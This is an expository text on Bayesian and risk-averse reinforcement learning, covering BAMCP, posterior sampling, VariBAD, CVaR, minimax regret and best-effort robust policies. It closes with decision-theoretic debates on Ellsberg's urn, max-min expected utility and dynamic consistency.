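The planners had between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step. Guez and colleagues reported the best parameter setting they found for each rival on each problem, whereas BAMCP used the same exploration constant throughout. SBOSS did worse with more computing time because combining more models made it too optimistic, so it explored too much.

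Another test of BAMCP used an infinite grid, where each row and column has its own hidden number and the chance of a reward in a cell is the product of the two. Finding a reward in one cell is therefore evidence about every other cell in its row and column. The agent collected more reward with the correct prior than with one that swapped the row and column parameters.

BAMCP can still fail to find the best plan within a realistic time limit. If that plan lies in a part of the tree where most returns are low, the search may rarely visit that part for a long time. Guez and colleagues note that this kind of search has no finite-time regret bounds.

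### Posterior sampling

A much cheaper method is to draw one model from the current belief and act as if it were true. This is posterior sampling, which William Thompson introduced for choosing between treatments in 1933 and Malcolm Strens extended to MDPs in 2000. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Draw a model from the current belief.
2. Compute an optimal policy for that model, as in an ordinary MDP.
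3. Follow the policy for one episode or a fixed number of steps.
4. Update the belief with the observed transitions.

The agent chooses each policy with the probability that the policy is optimal, given the agent's belief. It therefore explores a lot while it is unsure and less as evidence accumulates, without having to plan over future beliefs.

The drawback of this saving is that the agent ignores what it will learn and how long it will have to use it. In the two-step example, the agent tries the unknown action first with probability 45%, the chance that its draw of p exceeds 0.55. It may also try that action at the second step, when the information is useless. If it draws a new p at each step, its average return is 1.074, less than it would earn by always taking the safe action.

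Zintgraf and colleagues show a similar inefficiency in a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent has 15 steps before it returns to the start. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically, and from its second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal all along. An agent using posterior sampling repeatedly picks one possible goal and takes the shortest route there, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. It needs six episodes to reach the same level.

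Posterior sampling does much better over long periods. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, restate a result for bandits with A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. If the prior is right, posterior sampling's average regret per step over T steps is at most √(A ln A / (2T)). With two actions, the bound is 0.083 over 100 steps and 0.0083 over 10,000.

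This kind of result averages over the prior. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, instead seek a regret bound that holds for every MDP in a certain class. To get one, they make the sampling optimistic. Their agent draws several next-state distributions for each state and action, then plans as if it could choose the most favourable among them. This makes an unlucky draw less likely to keep the agent from a good action.

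### Policies that use a learned belief

BAMCP and posterior sampling both need an explicit prior and a way to update it. A designer may have neither, but may be able to train the agent on many related tasks. VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, uses such tasks to train three neural networks:

- An encoder reads everything the agent has seen and done in the current task. It outputs a mean and a variance for each of a few numbers that describe the task, and these serve as the belief.
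- A decoder takes numbers drawn from that belief and predicts the transitions and rewards of the whole run, including those still to come. Its errors train the encoder to extract what matters for prediction.
- A policy network receives the current state and the belief, and standard reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the return over the whole run.

Because the policy network receives the variance as well as the mean, it can learn to explore when uncertainty is high. Planning happens during training, so on a new task the agent only has to run the encoder and the policy network.

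In the grid with the hidden goal, VariBAD matched the fully informed agent from the third episode onward. Zintgraf and colleagues also tested it on four simulated robot tasks, such as running forwards or backwards when the agent can learn the correct direction only from its rewards. Only VariBAD and an older method, RL², adapted within the first episode. RL² also feeds past experience into a recurrent network but has no decoder, and it did worse than VariBAD on one of the tasks. PEARL, a method similar to posterior sampling, began to do well only in the third episode.

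VariBAD has no guarantee like BAMCP's, and its prior is the distribution of training tasks the designer chose. If a task falls outside that distribution, Zintgraf and colleagues expect the encoder to form a wrong belief that the policy network can't interpret.

Recent work has continued to move away from explicit priors. In their review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) judge the solutions of classical Bayesian reinforcement learning impractical for complex tasks. Cai and colleagues replace the belief about hidden parameters with a sequence model, a network that predicts the next outcome of an action from its description and its earlier outcomes. Before each choice, the network generates all the outcomes the agent has not yet seen, one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account.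 The agent then takes the action with the best average outcome. If the predictions are exactly right, this is the same as posterior sampling.

The network has to generate a long series of outcomes because a prediction of only the next one doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from randomness or from missing knowledge. For example, a fair coin and a coin that always lands on the same unknown side both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. After seeing that toss, we can predict every later toss of the second coin, but the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads each time.

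In a simulated problem with ten actions, the method had almost as little regret as posterior sampling with the true prior. Cai and colleagues also applied it to recommending news, with about 11,000 real articles and their headlines as prior information. They mention that Tan and colleagues (2026) explore with a pretrained network called TabPFN but use a statistical approximation to measure uncertainty. Cai and colleagues' experiments all concern bandits, so they don't test how well the approach would plan through a series of changing states.

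### A good average and a bad environment

Bayes-optimality guarantees the highest average return under the agent's prior. It does not guarantee a good return in any particular environment. In the two-step example, the Bayes-optimal plan earns

p + p² + 0.55(1 − p)

for a given p, and this is less than 1.10 whenever p is below 0.55. The agent's own prior gives that a 55% chance, so the agent expects the plan to do worse than playing safe more often than not. If p is 0, it earns 0.55, half of what the robust plan guarantees. The plan has the higher average because its gains are larger than its losses, reaching 0.90 when p is 1. A risk-averse agent could reasonably prefer to play safe.

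A Bayes-optimal agent may also stop learning before it has found the best action. Suppose it faces the same two actions forever, with a discount factor of 0.9. It tries the unknown action first, but if that try fails, the chance of a high p no longer justifies another. It then takes the safe action forever and learns nothing more about p. If p is really 0.9, this happens at least 10% of the time, and the agent then earns 0.55 per step instead of 0.9. With posterior sampling, the agent would still try the unknown action with probability 20% at the step after the failure. It would be more likely to discover a high p eventually, although its average return under the prior would be lower.

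### Priors that give the truth too little weight

The averages so far assume that the prior matches how often each kind of environment occurs. A prior can include the true environment but give it so little weight that the agent never collects the evidence that would correct the prior. This differs from having only false hypotheses, because the right data would still lead the agent to the truth.

Cai and colleagues give an example with safe actions, which succeed half the time, and risky ones, which succeed either three quarters or one quarter of the time. The two kinds of risky action are equally common, but the agent's prior gives the good kind a probability of only 1/T², where T is the number of steps. With one safe action, one risky action and T = 1,000, that probability is one in a million. An agent using posterior sampling tries the risky action only when it draws the good value, so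 the chance that it ever does so is at most 0.1%. In half of cases the risky action is good, and the agent then loses 0.25 at nearly every step. Its average regret is therefore about 0.125 per step, and a longer horizon does not reduce it if the prior probability keeps shrinking as 1/T².

About 25 tries would usually be enough to overturn this prior if the risky action were good, but an exact Bayes-optimal planner would not make them either. Finding a good risky action could gain it at most 250 over the 1,000 steps. Under the prior, the chance of that is one in a million, so the expected gain is at most 0.00025, while a single try lowers expected reward by about 0.25. The failure is due entirely to the prior, so better planning cannot fix it.

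This result is compatible with the familiar claim that data eventually outweigh any prior that gives the truth some probability. Cai and colleagues explain that the claim applies when the problem and the prior stay fixed as the number of steps grows. With a fixed weight of one in a million, posterior sampling would eventually try the risky action, though only after about a million steps on average. In worst-case results, the prior can become more misleading as the horizon grows.

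Cai and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra regret per step from a wrong prior. The bound does not shrink with time, and it depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution of environments from the prior. This divergence is large when the prior gives very little weight to environments that occur often.

Low prior weights also make a well-informed agent efficient. If an action has less than a 1/T chance of being the best, posterior sampling takes it less than once on average over T steps. A news service with thousands of articles could not test each one thoroughly, so it benefits from ignoring those with unpromising headlines, as long as its predictions are sound.

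A designer who lacks good evidence against an action can assign a fairly small probability to its being good, and the agent will still try it. In the example with 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent tries the risky action if the good value has a probability of at least about 0.3%. At that probability, if the action is bad, the agent gives up after two tries on average and loses 0.5. If the action is good, the agent has a two-thirds chance of staying with it and gaining about 250.

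## Criteria between the average and the worst case

A Bayes-optimal agent may do badly in an environment it considers unlikely, and a robust agent may give up a lot in likely environments to protect itself in an unlikely one. Several criteria lie between these two. To compare them, suppose an agent has three possible models and two plans, with these expected returns:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
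|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's belief | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Return of plan A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Return of plan B | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The choice between the plans depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 9.0 | 6.8 | A |
| Return guaranteed with 90% belief | 10 | 7 | A |
| Average over the worst 20% of belief | 5 | 6 | B |
| Worst case | 0 | 5 | B |
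| Largest regret, if these are the only plans | 5 | 3 | B |

### Averaging over models without learning

Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, study an agent with a finite list of MDPs. These have the same states, actions and number of steps, but may differ in their rewards and transition probabilities. If model m has weight λ(m) and policy π has expected return v(π, m) in it, the policy's weighted value is

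W(π) = Σ λ(m) v(π, m)

If the policy could use the whole history, maximising W would be a Bayes-adaptive problem with the weights as the prior. Steimle and colleagues consider only policies that choose an action from the current state and time step. They acknowledge that policies with memory can do better, but such policies are harder to put into practice, because a clinic can print a table of treatments by condition and month but not one that covers every possible history.

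Planning with the average of the models' transition probabilities is simpler, but it can give the wrong value for a plan, as it did for the earlier process with an unknown chance of continuing. The planner may then choose a worse policy. Steimle and colleagues find that the loss tends to be larger when the models differ more. When the models are similar, planning with their average may be nearly optimal.

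Finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard, because one policy has to serve every model. With 10 states, 10 time steps and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Steimle and colleagues search them by branch and bound:

1. Let each model have its own optimal policy. The weighted sum of the resulting returns is an upper bound on what a shared policy can earn.
2. Pick a state and time step where these policies disagree, and create one branch for each action. Within a branch, every model must use that action there.
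3. Recompute the upper bound for each branch, and discard the branch if the bound is below the return of the best shared policy found so far.
4. Repeat until no branches remain.

The search's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of states and time steps, but only linearly with the number of models. It clearly outperformed general integer-programming methods on problems based on machine maintenance.

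The main objection to the weighted value is that it ignores risk from uncertainty about the model, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) points out. One reply is that risk matters less when an agent makes many separate decisions. A firm that used plan A in hundreds of markets, each with its own independently drawn model, would earn close to 9.0 per market. The reply fails if the same unknown model governs every market, because then the firm has a 10% chance of earning nothing anywhere.

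### A guarantee at a chosen level of belief

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed percentile optimisation in 2010. The agent chooses a small probability ε and looks for the policy with the highest return y that it can guarantee with probability 1 − ε:

maximise y over policies π, subject to P( v(π, M) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here M is a model drawn from the agent's belief. The best y for each policy is its value at risk over models. With ε = 0.10, plan A guarantees 10. With ε = 0.05, the agent can no longer ignore model 3, so plan A guarantees 0 and plan B guarantees 5. At ε = 0, the criterion becomes the worst case over all models with positive probability.

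Percentile optimisation is NP-hard in general, according to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues. They describe Delage and Mannor's approximation, which maximises a simpler function of the policy. The resulting policy falls short of the best guarantee by at most an amount proportional to 1/√(εN), where N is the smallest number of transitions observed for any state and action. Multiplying N by 100 makes this bound ten times smaller, but a single action with few observations can keep it large. The simpler function isn't convex, so a search may stop at a poor policy, though global optimisation has found useful ones in practice.

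The percentile criterion ignores how bad the excluded cases are, which is a serious defect. Plan A would still guarantee 10 with 90% belief if it returned −1,000 in model 3. The guarantee can also jump. If the belief in model 3 rose from 0.10 to 0.11, plan A's 90% guarantee would fall from 10 to 0. Checking several values of ε would reveal the jump, but averaging over the bad cases is a more direct remedy.

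### The average of the worst models

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) over models at level α is a policy's average return over the worst fraction α of the agent's belief. To compute it for one policy, we sort the models from lowest to highest return, add up their probabilities until the total reaches α, and take the probability-weighted average of the returns over that portion. For plan A at α = 0.2, the portion includes all of model 3, which has probability 0.1 and returns 0, and another 0.1 of probability from the models that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10)/0.2 = 5.

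An equivalent definition describes an opponent who changes the agent's beliefs:

CVaR(π) = min over weights w of Σ w(m) v(π, m), where 0 ≤ w(m) ≤ λ(m)/α and the weights sum to 1

At α = 1 the opponent can't change the beliefs, so CVaR equals the average. At α = 0.2 it can multiply any belief by up to five, so it raises model 3's weight from 0.10 to 0.50. At α = 0.1 or below it can put all the weight on model 3, which gives the worst case. Plan B has the higher CVaR when α is below about 0.27, and plan A does when α is above that.

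A smoother alternative is exponential utility, which Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply to the expected return under each model:

U(π) = (1/β) ln Σ λ(m) exp( β v(π, m) )

In exponential utility, a negative β makes the agent averse to model risk. For small β, the score is close to the average return plus β/2 times the variance across models. Plan A scores 8.4 and plan B 6.8 at β = −0.1, but A drops to 4.5 and B to 6.7 at β = −0.5. Policy gradient optimises the policy for both exponential utility and CVaR by sampling models from the belief and adjusting the policy's parameters in small steps.

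Their experiments give little evidence about which attitude to risk works best. In a grid task, the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the CVaR policy and the policy with β = −0.001 were both too cautious, while the policies with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral one. Since −0.001 is the least risk-averse of the three β values, noisy training may explain the result better than attitudes to risk do.

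Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that aversion to model risk suits tasks such as autonomous driving, where they think the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. In other tasks, CVaR over models can overlook large risks because it uses only the expected return in each model. If plan A returned either 20 or 0 with equal probability in models 1 and 2, its CVaR over models would be the same as before.

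### Covering chance and model uncertainty together

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In its example, an automated taxi can take a route through the city centre that has the shortest average journey, but heavy traffic combined with a run of red lights can make it extremely slow. The taxi can learn about the day's traffic as it drives, but the lights are random. A criterion that considers only one of these sources of uncertainty underestimates the risk, because the worst outcomes combine both.

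Rigter and colleagues prove that this CVaR equals the expected return against an opponent who can change both the prior and the transition probabilities. The opponent may multiply the probability of each model, and of each transition within it, by its own factor, but the product of the factors along any possible history can be at most 1/α.

For example, suppose a task returns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It never fails under a good model and fails half the time under a bad one, which has probability 0.1. At α = 0.05, the opponent can multiply probabilities by at most 20. It can make the bad model certain by multiplying its probability by ten, and make failure within that model certain by multiplying its probability by two, so the CVaR of the total return is 0. The CVaR over models is 5, because the bad model's expected return is 5.

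To plan with this criterion, Rigter and colleagues set up a two-player game and add to the state a number y, which starts at α and records how much of the opponent's budget remains:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. For each possible next state s′, the opponent picks a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y, such that the altered probabilities still sum to 1.
3. The next state is drawn from the altered probabilities, and y becomes y × ξ(s′).

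If the opponent raises the probability of the transition that then occurs, y rises and the opponent has less power left. Rigter and colleagues search this game with a version of BAMCP, the tree search described earlier. Since the opponent has infinitely many choices, the search starts with a few and gradually adds others that a statistical model predicts will do the most harm. Unlike BAMCP, this version has to update the belief throughout the tree, because the opponent's options depend on the transition probabilities under the current belief. This rules out complex priors and makes the search slower.

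One test was a car navigation task with four types of road, each with unknown travel times. The car earned 80 for arriving, minus the time taken. The table gives results over 2,000 episodes, each with a model drawn from the prior:

| Planner | Average of worst 3% | Average of worst 20% | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.2 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
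| Risk-averse, α = 0.03 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |

Caution therefore raised the average of the worst 20% by 6.3 and lowered the overall average by 11.8. At α = 0.03, a policy-gradient method scored 23.92, slightly better than the risk-averse search, but it needed more than ten hours of training and did worse at α = 0.2.

The other test was a betting game. The agent starts with 10 and can bet over six rounds, and the prior gives an average chance of winning of 10/11. At α = 0.03 the risk-averse search ended with 10.00 on average, so it hardly bet. A planner that assumed a fixed 10/11 chance of winning each round bet more, and its worst 3% of games averaged 0. With a fixed chance, the probability of two losses in a row is 0.8%, but under the prior it is 5%, because a first loss is strong evidence that the odds are bad.

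### When the game overstates the guarantee

Rigter and colleagues took the idea of tracking y from earlier work on ordinary MDPs. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method can fail to find the best policy, however precisely the computer represents y. The paper lists the Bayes-adaptive version among those affected.

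A small example shows the failure. An agent has an equal chance of reaching a state with a reward of 9 or a state where it must choose between a sure 4 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and 0. At α = 0.5, a plan to take the sure 4 has a CVaR of 4. A plan to gamble has a CVaR of 4.5, because the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between 0 and 9. No plan has a higher CVaR, even with randomisation, but the game has a value of 4.83. In the game, the agent can look at y and take the sure 4 when the opponent has made the choice state only a little more likely, but gamble when the opponent has made it much more likely. A real agent faces no such opponent and must settle on one action.

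Hau and colleagues confirm that this problem does not arise when evaluating a fixed policy that does not depend on y. Godbout and Durand (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that when a policy depends on y, the computed value may exceed the policy's true CVaR but never falls below it. They also give an MDP where no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting α, and recommend training a separate policy for each risk level. Other methods track the reward collected so far instead of y. Hau and colleagues note that their result does not affect these methods, but researchers have considered them inefficient because the running total can take a continuous range of values.

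The navigation scores remain valid because Rigter and colleagues measured them on simulated returns. In the betting game, however, they call their search near-optimal because it came close to a value-iteration method that also tracks y. That method is not guaranteed to be optimal.

The same example shows another drawback of CVaR, time inconsistency. At the start, the agent prefers the plan to gamble. If it reaches the choice state and applies the same criterion to what remains, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is worth 0, so it prefers the sure 4. The agent can avoid this reversal by keeping to its original plan, but then it has to take a gamble that looks too risky from the choice state.

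### Minimax regret

Minimax regret measures a policy's regret in each model against the best return possible there, and chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

min over π of max over m of [ max over π′ of v(π′, m) − v(π, m) ]

Minimax regret avoids a weakness of worst-case planning. Suppose plan B returned only 0.1 in model 3 instead of 5. A worst-case planner would still choose B, gaining 0.1 over plan A in that model and giving up 3 in each of the others. The largest regret would be 0.1 for plan A and 3 for plan B, so a minimax-regret planner would choose A.

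To find a minimax regret policy for an MDP with a finite list of models, a planner first solves each model separately to find its best return. It then looks for the single policy whose largest shortfall from these returns is smallest. Steimle and colleagues do this with an integer program or an adapted version of their branch-and-bound algorithm. Rigter developed an approximate method and later issued a correction withdrawing the claim that it was exact under certain assumptions.

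One criticism of minimax regret is that adding a plan the agent will not choose can change its decision. Suppose the original table also included a plan C that returns 14 in model 1 and 0 in the others. This raises the best return in model 1, so plan B's largest regret rises from 3 to 7, while plan A's stays at 5 and plan C's is 10. The agent now prefers A to B, even though neither plan has changed.

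A defender of minimax regret can reply that C reveals a real missed opportunity, since B earns only half of what is possible in model 1. In an MDP, the benchmark is also the best return over all allowed policies, so it doesn't depend on which plans are listed, though giving the agent a new action can change it. Minimax regret also ignores the agent's beliefs. In the original table, B would have the lower maximum regret even if model 3 had a probability of one in a million, so the designer has to decide which models are plausible enough to include.

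### Choosing among equally robust policies

Many policies can have the same robust value but different values elsewhere in the uncertainty set, as the coin-tossing and learning policies did when p could be anything from 0 to 1.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for breaking such ties between stationary policies. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. The paper proves that there is always a best-effort policy with the highest robust value.

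In their example, action 1 leads from a poor state to a rewarding one with probability x, and action 2 does so with probability 2x, where x can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, x is 0 and every policy earns nothing, so all policies are equally robust. Action 2 is better for every other x. At x = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it earns 6.21, compared with 4.50 for action 1.

Their algorithm, for s-rectangular sets, works as follows:

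1. Find all policies with the highest robust value. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
2. Otherwise, keep the policies that earn the most under the most favourable model in the set. If only one remains, it is best-effort.
3. If several remain, compare how their values change as the model moves away from the worst case toward the best. Keep those whose values rise fastest at first. If there are still ties, make a similar comparison starting from the best case.

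Abate and colleagues tested this on grids where a robot may slip and stay in place. Each direction had two actions, one with a known chance of slipping and one whose chance could be the same or lower. The two have the same worst case, but only the second is best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, chose the second action in between 21% and 90% of states, depending largely on which action the input file listed first. With the tie-breaking rule, it chose the second action in every state. The rule increased the running time on grids with 10,000 states from about 50 seconds to about 56. In the researchers' own solver for s-rectangular sets, comparing the rates of change added less than 10% to the running time.

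These grids had a tie in every state by design, so the experiments don't show how often ties occur in practice. The rule also doesn't help when one policy has even a slightly higher guarantee. In the table of two plans, neither plan dominates the other, so the agent chooses by the worst case alone and takes B. It would do the same if B returned only 0.001 in model 3. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the rule to policies whose guarantees are nearly the highest, which would let an agent give up a little protection for a much better return elsewhere. Someone would then have to decide how much it may give up.

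## Whether it is rational to plan for the worst case

Decision theorists judge a rule for choosing under uncertainty by its axioms, general conditions on an agent's preferences. Leonard Savage published the best-known set in 1954. An agent whose preferences satisfy them acts as if she assigned each event a single probability and maximised expected utility, where utility measures how much she values an outcome. The case for planning with a set of models starts from a thought experiment in which many sensible people violate one of these axioms.

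### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the experiment in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion nobody knows. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent can choose between bets that pay 1 or nothing:

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
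| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer "red" to "black" and prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet with a known probability of winning, which is 1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "black or yellow".

No single probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring "red" to "black" implies P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

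These people violate the sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same amount on some event, changing that amount for both should not change which one the agent prefers. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, so a Bayesian can call the common choices a mistake. A defender can reply that the payment on yellow matters because black and yellow together make up exactly 60 balls, so a bet that pays on both has a known chance of winning, however many balls are black.

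Formenti considers the common choices defensible even for a fully rational agent, at least when the stakes are high. He also cites Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, who argue that any prior is arbitrary when neither past frequencies nor a real symmetry supports it, and that admitting this may be more rational than adopting a prior for the sake of consistency.

### Max-min expected utility

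Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) gave axioms for an agent who uses a set C of probability distributions and values a prospect f at

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) u(f(s))

where s is the state of the world, here the colour of the ball, and u is utility. This is max-min expected utility, and a policy's robust value is the same calculation applied to transition models. If C contains every possible proportion of black to yellow, "red" is worth 1/3 and "black" is worth 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. The agent therefore makes Ellsberg's choices.

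Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened an axiom called independence, which plays a role similar to the sure-thing principle. It requires that mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. A max-min agent violates it. She is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, since in the worst case each has no chance of winning. But if a coin toss decides whether she keeps her original bet or gets the bet on yellow, she prefers to start with black. That mixture wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, while starting with yellow leaves her with the bet on yellow either way.

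Two weaker conditions replace independence:

- Certainty independence requires only that mixing two prospects with the same sure outcome leaves their ranking unchanged. A sure outcome cannot offset doubt about anything else.
- Uncertainty aversion requires that if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Under some routine conditions, such as that the agent can rank any two prospects, these axioms hold exactly when the agent's preferences have the max-min form for some utility function and some convex set C.

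An agent can make Ellsberg's choices without judging each bet by its minimum expected utility. Formenti also describes the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in which the agent assigns a probability to each model and averages a concave function of the expected utilities. Suppose she thinks the urn is equally likely to have no black balls or 60, and she averages square roots. When she squares the averages to return to the original scale, "red" is worth 0.33 and "black" 0.17, while "black or yellow" is worth 0.67 and "red or yellow" 0.62. She therefore makes Ellsberg's choices while still giving weight to the urn that favours each bet. These choices are evidence against requiring a single probability, but the case for using the minimum has to rest on Gilboa and Schmeidler's other axioms.

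### Where the set comes from

A common Bayesian objection is that a max-min choice depends on which models someone includes in the set. Suppose a bet on black pays 2 and a bet on red still pays 1, so red has an expected payoff of 0.33. If the agent thinks there are at least 14 black balls, black has a worst-case expected payoff of 28/90, or 0.31, and she bets on red. If she thinks there are at least 16, black's worst case is 0.36 and she bets on black. A Bayesian who considers all the remaining proportions equally likely bets on black either way, because she values that bet at 0.82 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

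The axioms do not determine where she should set the limit. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out, the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is purely subjective and has no formal connection to the agent's information. A Bayesian's prior is also a choice, so this objection alone doesn't show that the Bayesian approach is better. But a max-min agent does need a reason for the boundary of her set, because a barely credible model there can determine her choice. A confidence set built from data provides such a reason, but she has no data about the urn.

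### A plan that reverses

A more serious objection arises when the agent receives evidence before she acts. Suppose she can choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" now, or wait until someone tells her whether the ball is yellow. At present she prefers "black or yellow", which is worth 2/3 to her, to "red or yellow", which is worth 1/3.

If she learns that the ball is yellow, both bets pay 1. If she learns that it is not yellow, she applies Bayes' rule to each model separately. In an urn with b black balls, the probability of black is now b/(30 + b) and that of red is 30/(30 + b). Since b can be anything from 0 to 60, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and that of red from 1/3 to 1. The lowest expected payoff is now 1/3 for betting on red and 0 for betting on black, so she switches to "red or yellow". *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) uses a similar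 example, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow.

The switch can lead her to refuse free information. If she foresees it, she knows that waiting will leave her with "red or yellow", which she now values at 1/3. Choosing at once gives her a bet she values at 2/3, so she would pay up to 1/3 not to hear about the ball. A Bayesian never pays to avoid information of this kind. She values a plan at the average of its values after each possible message, so choosing the best bet after each message cannot lower that average. The max-min agent's value for a plan isn't such an average, because after the message she judges black by one possible urn and red by another.

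According to *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020), allowing for ambiguity aversion generally means giving up one of two principles. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to stick to her original plan when she receives evidence that the plan allowed for. Consequentialism requires her to ignore what would have happened in cases that the evidence has ruled out. In the paper's experiment, people chose bets before and after a signal about an Ellsberg-style urn, and most ambiguity-neutral participants satisfied both principles. This result doesn't show which principle an ambiguity-averse agent should abandon.

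An agent who abandons consequentialism keeps her bet on "black or yellow" after hearing that the ball is not yellow, because she judges the whole plan as it looked at the start, when the payment on yellow made up for her doubt about black. The street vendor in the earlier example needed the same resolve to open her umbrella stall half the time.

The objection therefore succeeds against a max-min agent who chooses afresh at every step and whose set resembles the one for the urn, but not against one who chooses a complete policy in advance and reliably follows it. The second agent keeps the guarantee of 2/3 and has no reason to pay to avoid the message.

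Replacing the minimum with a milder rule doesn't remove the difficulty. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent who averages square roots values a bet on red at 0.47 and one on black at 0.38, so she also reverses her plan. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) characterises when such an agent can satisfy both principles, and the condition resembles rectangularity. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose a different way to revise beliefs, which works backwards from the final outcomes and satisfies consequentialism. Their agents' preferences don't change over time, but the agents may care about when uncertainty resolves.

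### What consistency costs

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, answer the objection by restricting the set of distributions. They take dynamic consistency as an axiom, arguing that it is intuitive in a wide range of situations, and show that it leads to rectangular sets, with Bayes' rule applied to each distribution separately. Rectangularity also ensures that an agent that solves a robust MDP never has a reason to abandon its policy halfway.

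To make the set for the urn rectangular, the agent must let nature choose two numbers separately:

- the probability of yellow, between 0 and 2/3;
- the probability of black if the ball is not yellow, also between 0 and 2/3.

The agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red, but the new set contains combinations that no such urn produces. If both numbers are 0, all 90 balls are red. If both are 2/3, the urn has 60 yellow balls, 20 black and 10 red.

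With this set, "black or yellow" is worth 0, because every ball might be red, and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. She now prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the message, so she is consistent. But she has given up a bet she knows wins two times in three for one that might win only one time in three.

The set also depends on what she expects to learn. If someone were going to tell her whether the ball is black, she would need a different rectangular set for the same urn. Epstein and Schneider's reply works when the probabilities at different stages can vary separately. But in the urn, one fixed proportion determines all of them, and rectangularity achieves consistency by discarding a known fact.

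### A price for leaving the model

Max-min expected utility treats every distribution in the set alike and ignores every distribution outside it. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) axiomatised a more gradual rule, in which nature may choose any distribution p but must pay a cost that depends on p. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had already used an important case in economics. Their multiplier criterion starts from one reference model q and makes the cost proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

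V(f) = min over p of { Σ p(s) u(f(s)) + λ KL(p, q) }

Here KL(p, q) is the divergence of p from q, and λ is the weight of the penalty on that divergence. A lower λ penalizes departures from q less, so it represents greater distrust of the model.

The worst p is proportional to q(s) exp(−u(f(s))/λ), as it was for uncertainty sets defined by the same divergence. In that problem the radius was fixed and λ adjusted to it, whereas here λ is fixed. Substituting the worst p into the criterion gives the closed form

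V(f) = −λ ln Σ q(s) exp(−u(f(s))/λ)

Suppose the reference model gives a plan a 90% chance of returning 10 and a 10% chance of returning 0, so its expected return is 9. At λ = 5, the sum is 0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1 = 0.222, its logarithm is −1.506, and the plan is worth 7.53. At λ = 10, the plan is worth 8.41. An agent who could instead receive a sure payment of 8 therefore takes the payment at λ = 5 and the plan at λ = 10, switching at about λ = 6.6. The plan's value approaches its expected return of 9 as λ grows, and falls to the worst outcome, 0, as λ approaches 0.

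The agent can check whether her λ is sensible by looking at the worst distribution it produces. At λ = 5, that distribution raises the chance of failure from 10% to 45%. If the plan has failed twice in 20 independent trials, a 45% failure rate is hard to believe, because it would produce two or fewer failures only about 0.1% of the time. A higher λ would then be more reasonable.

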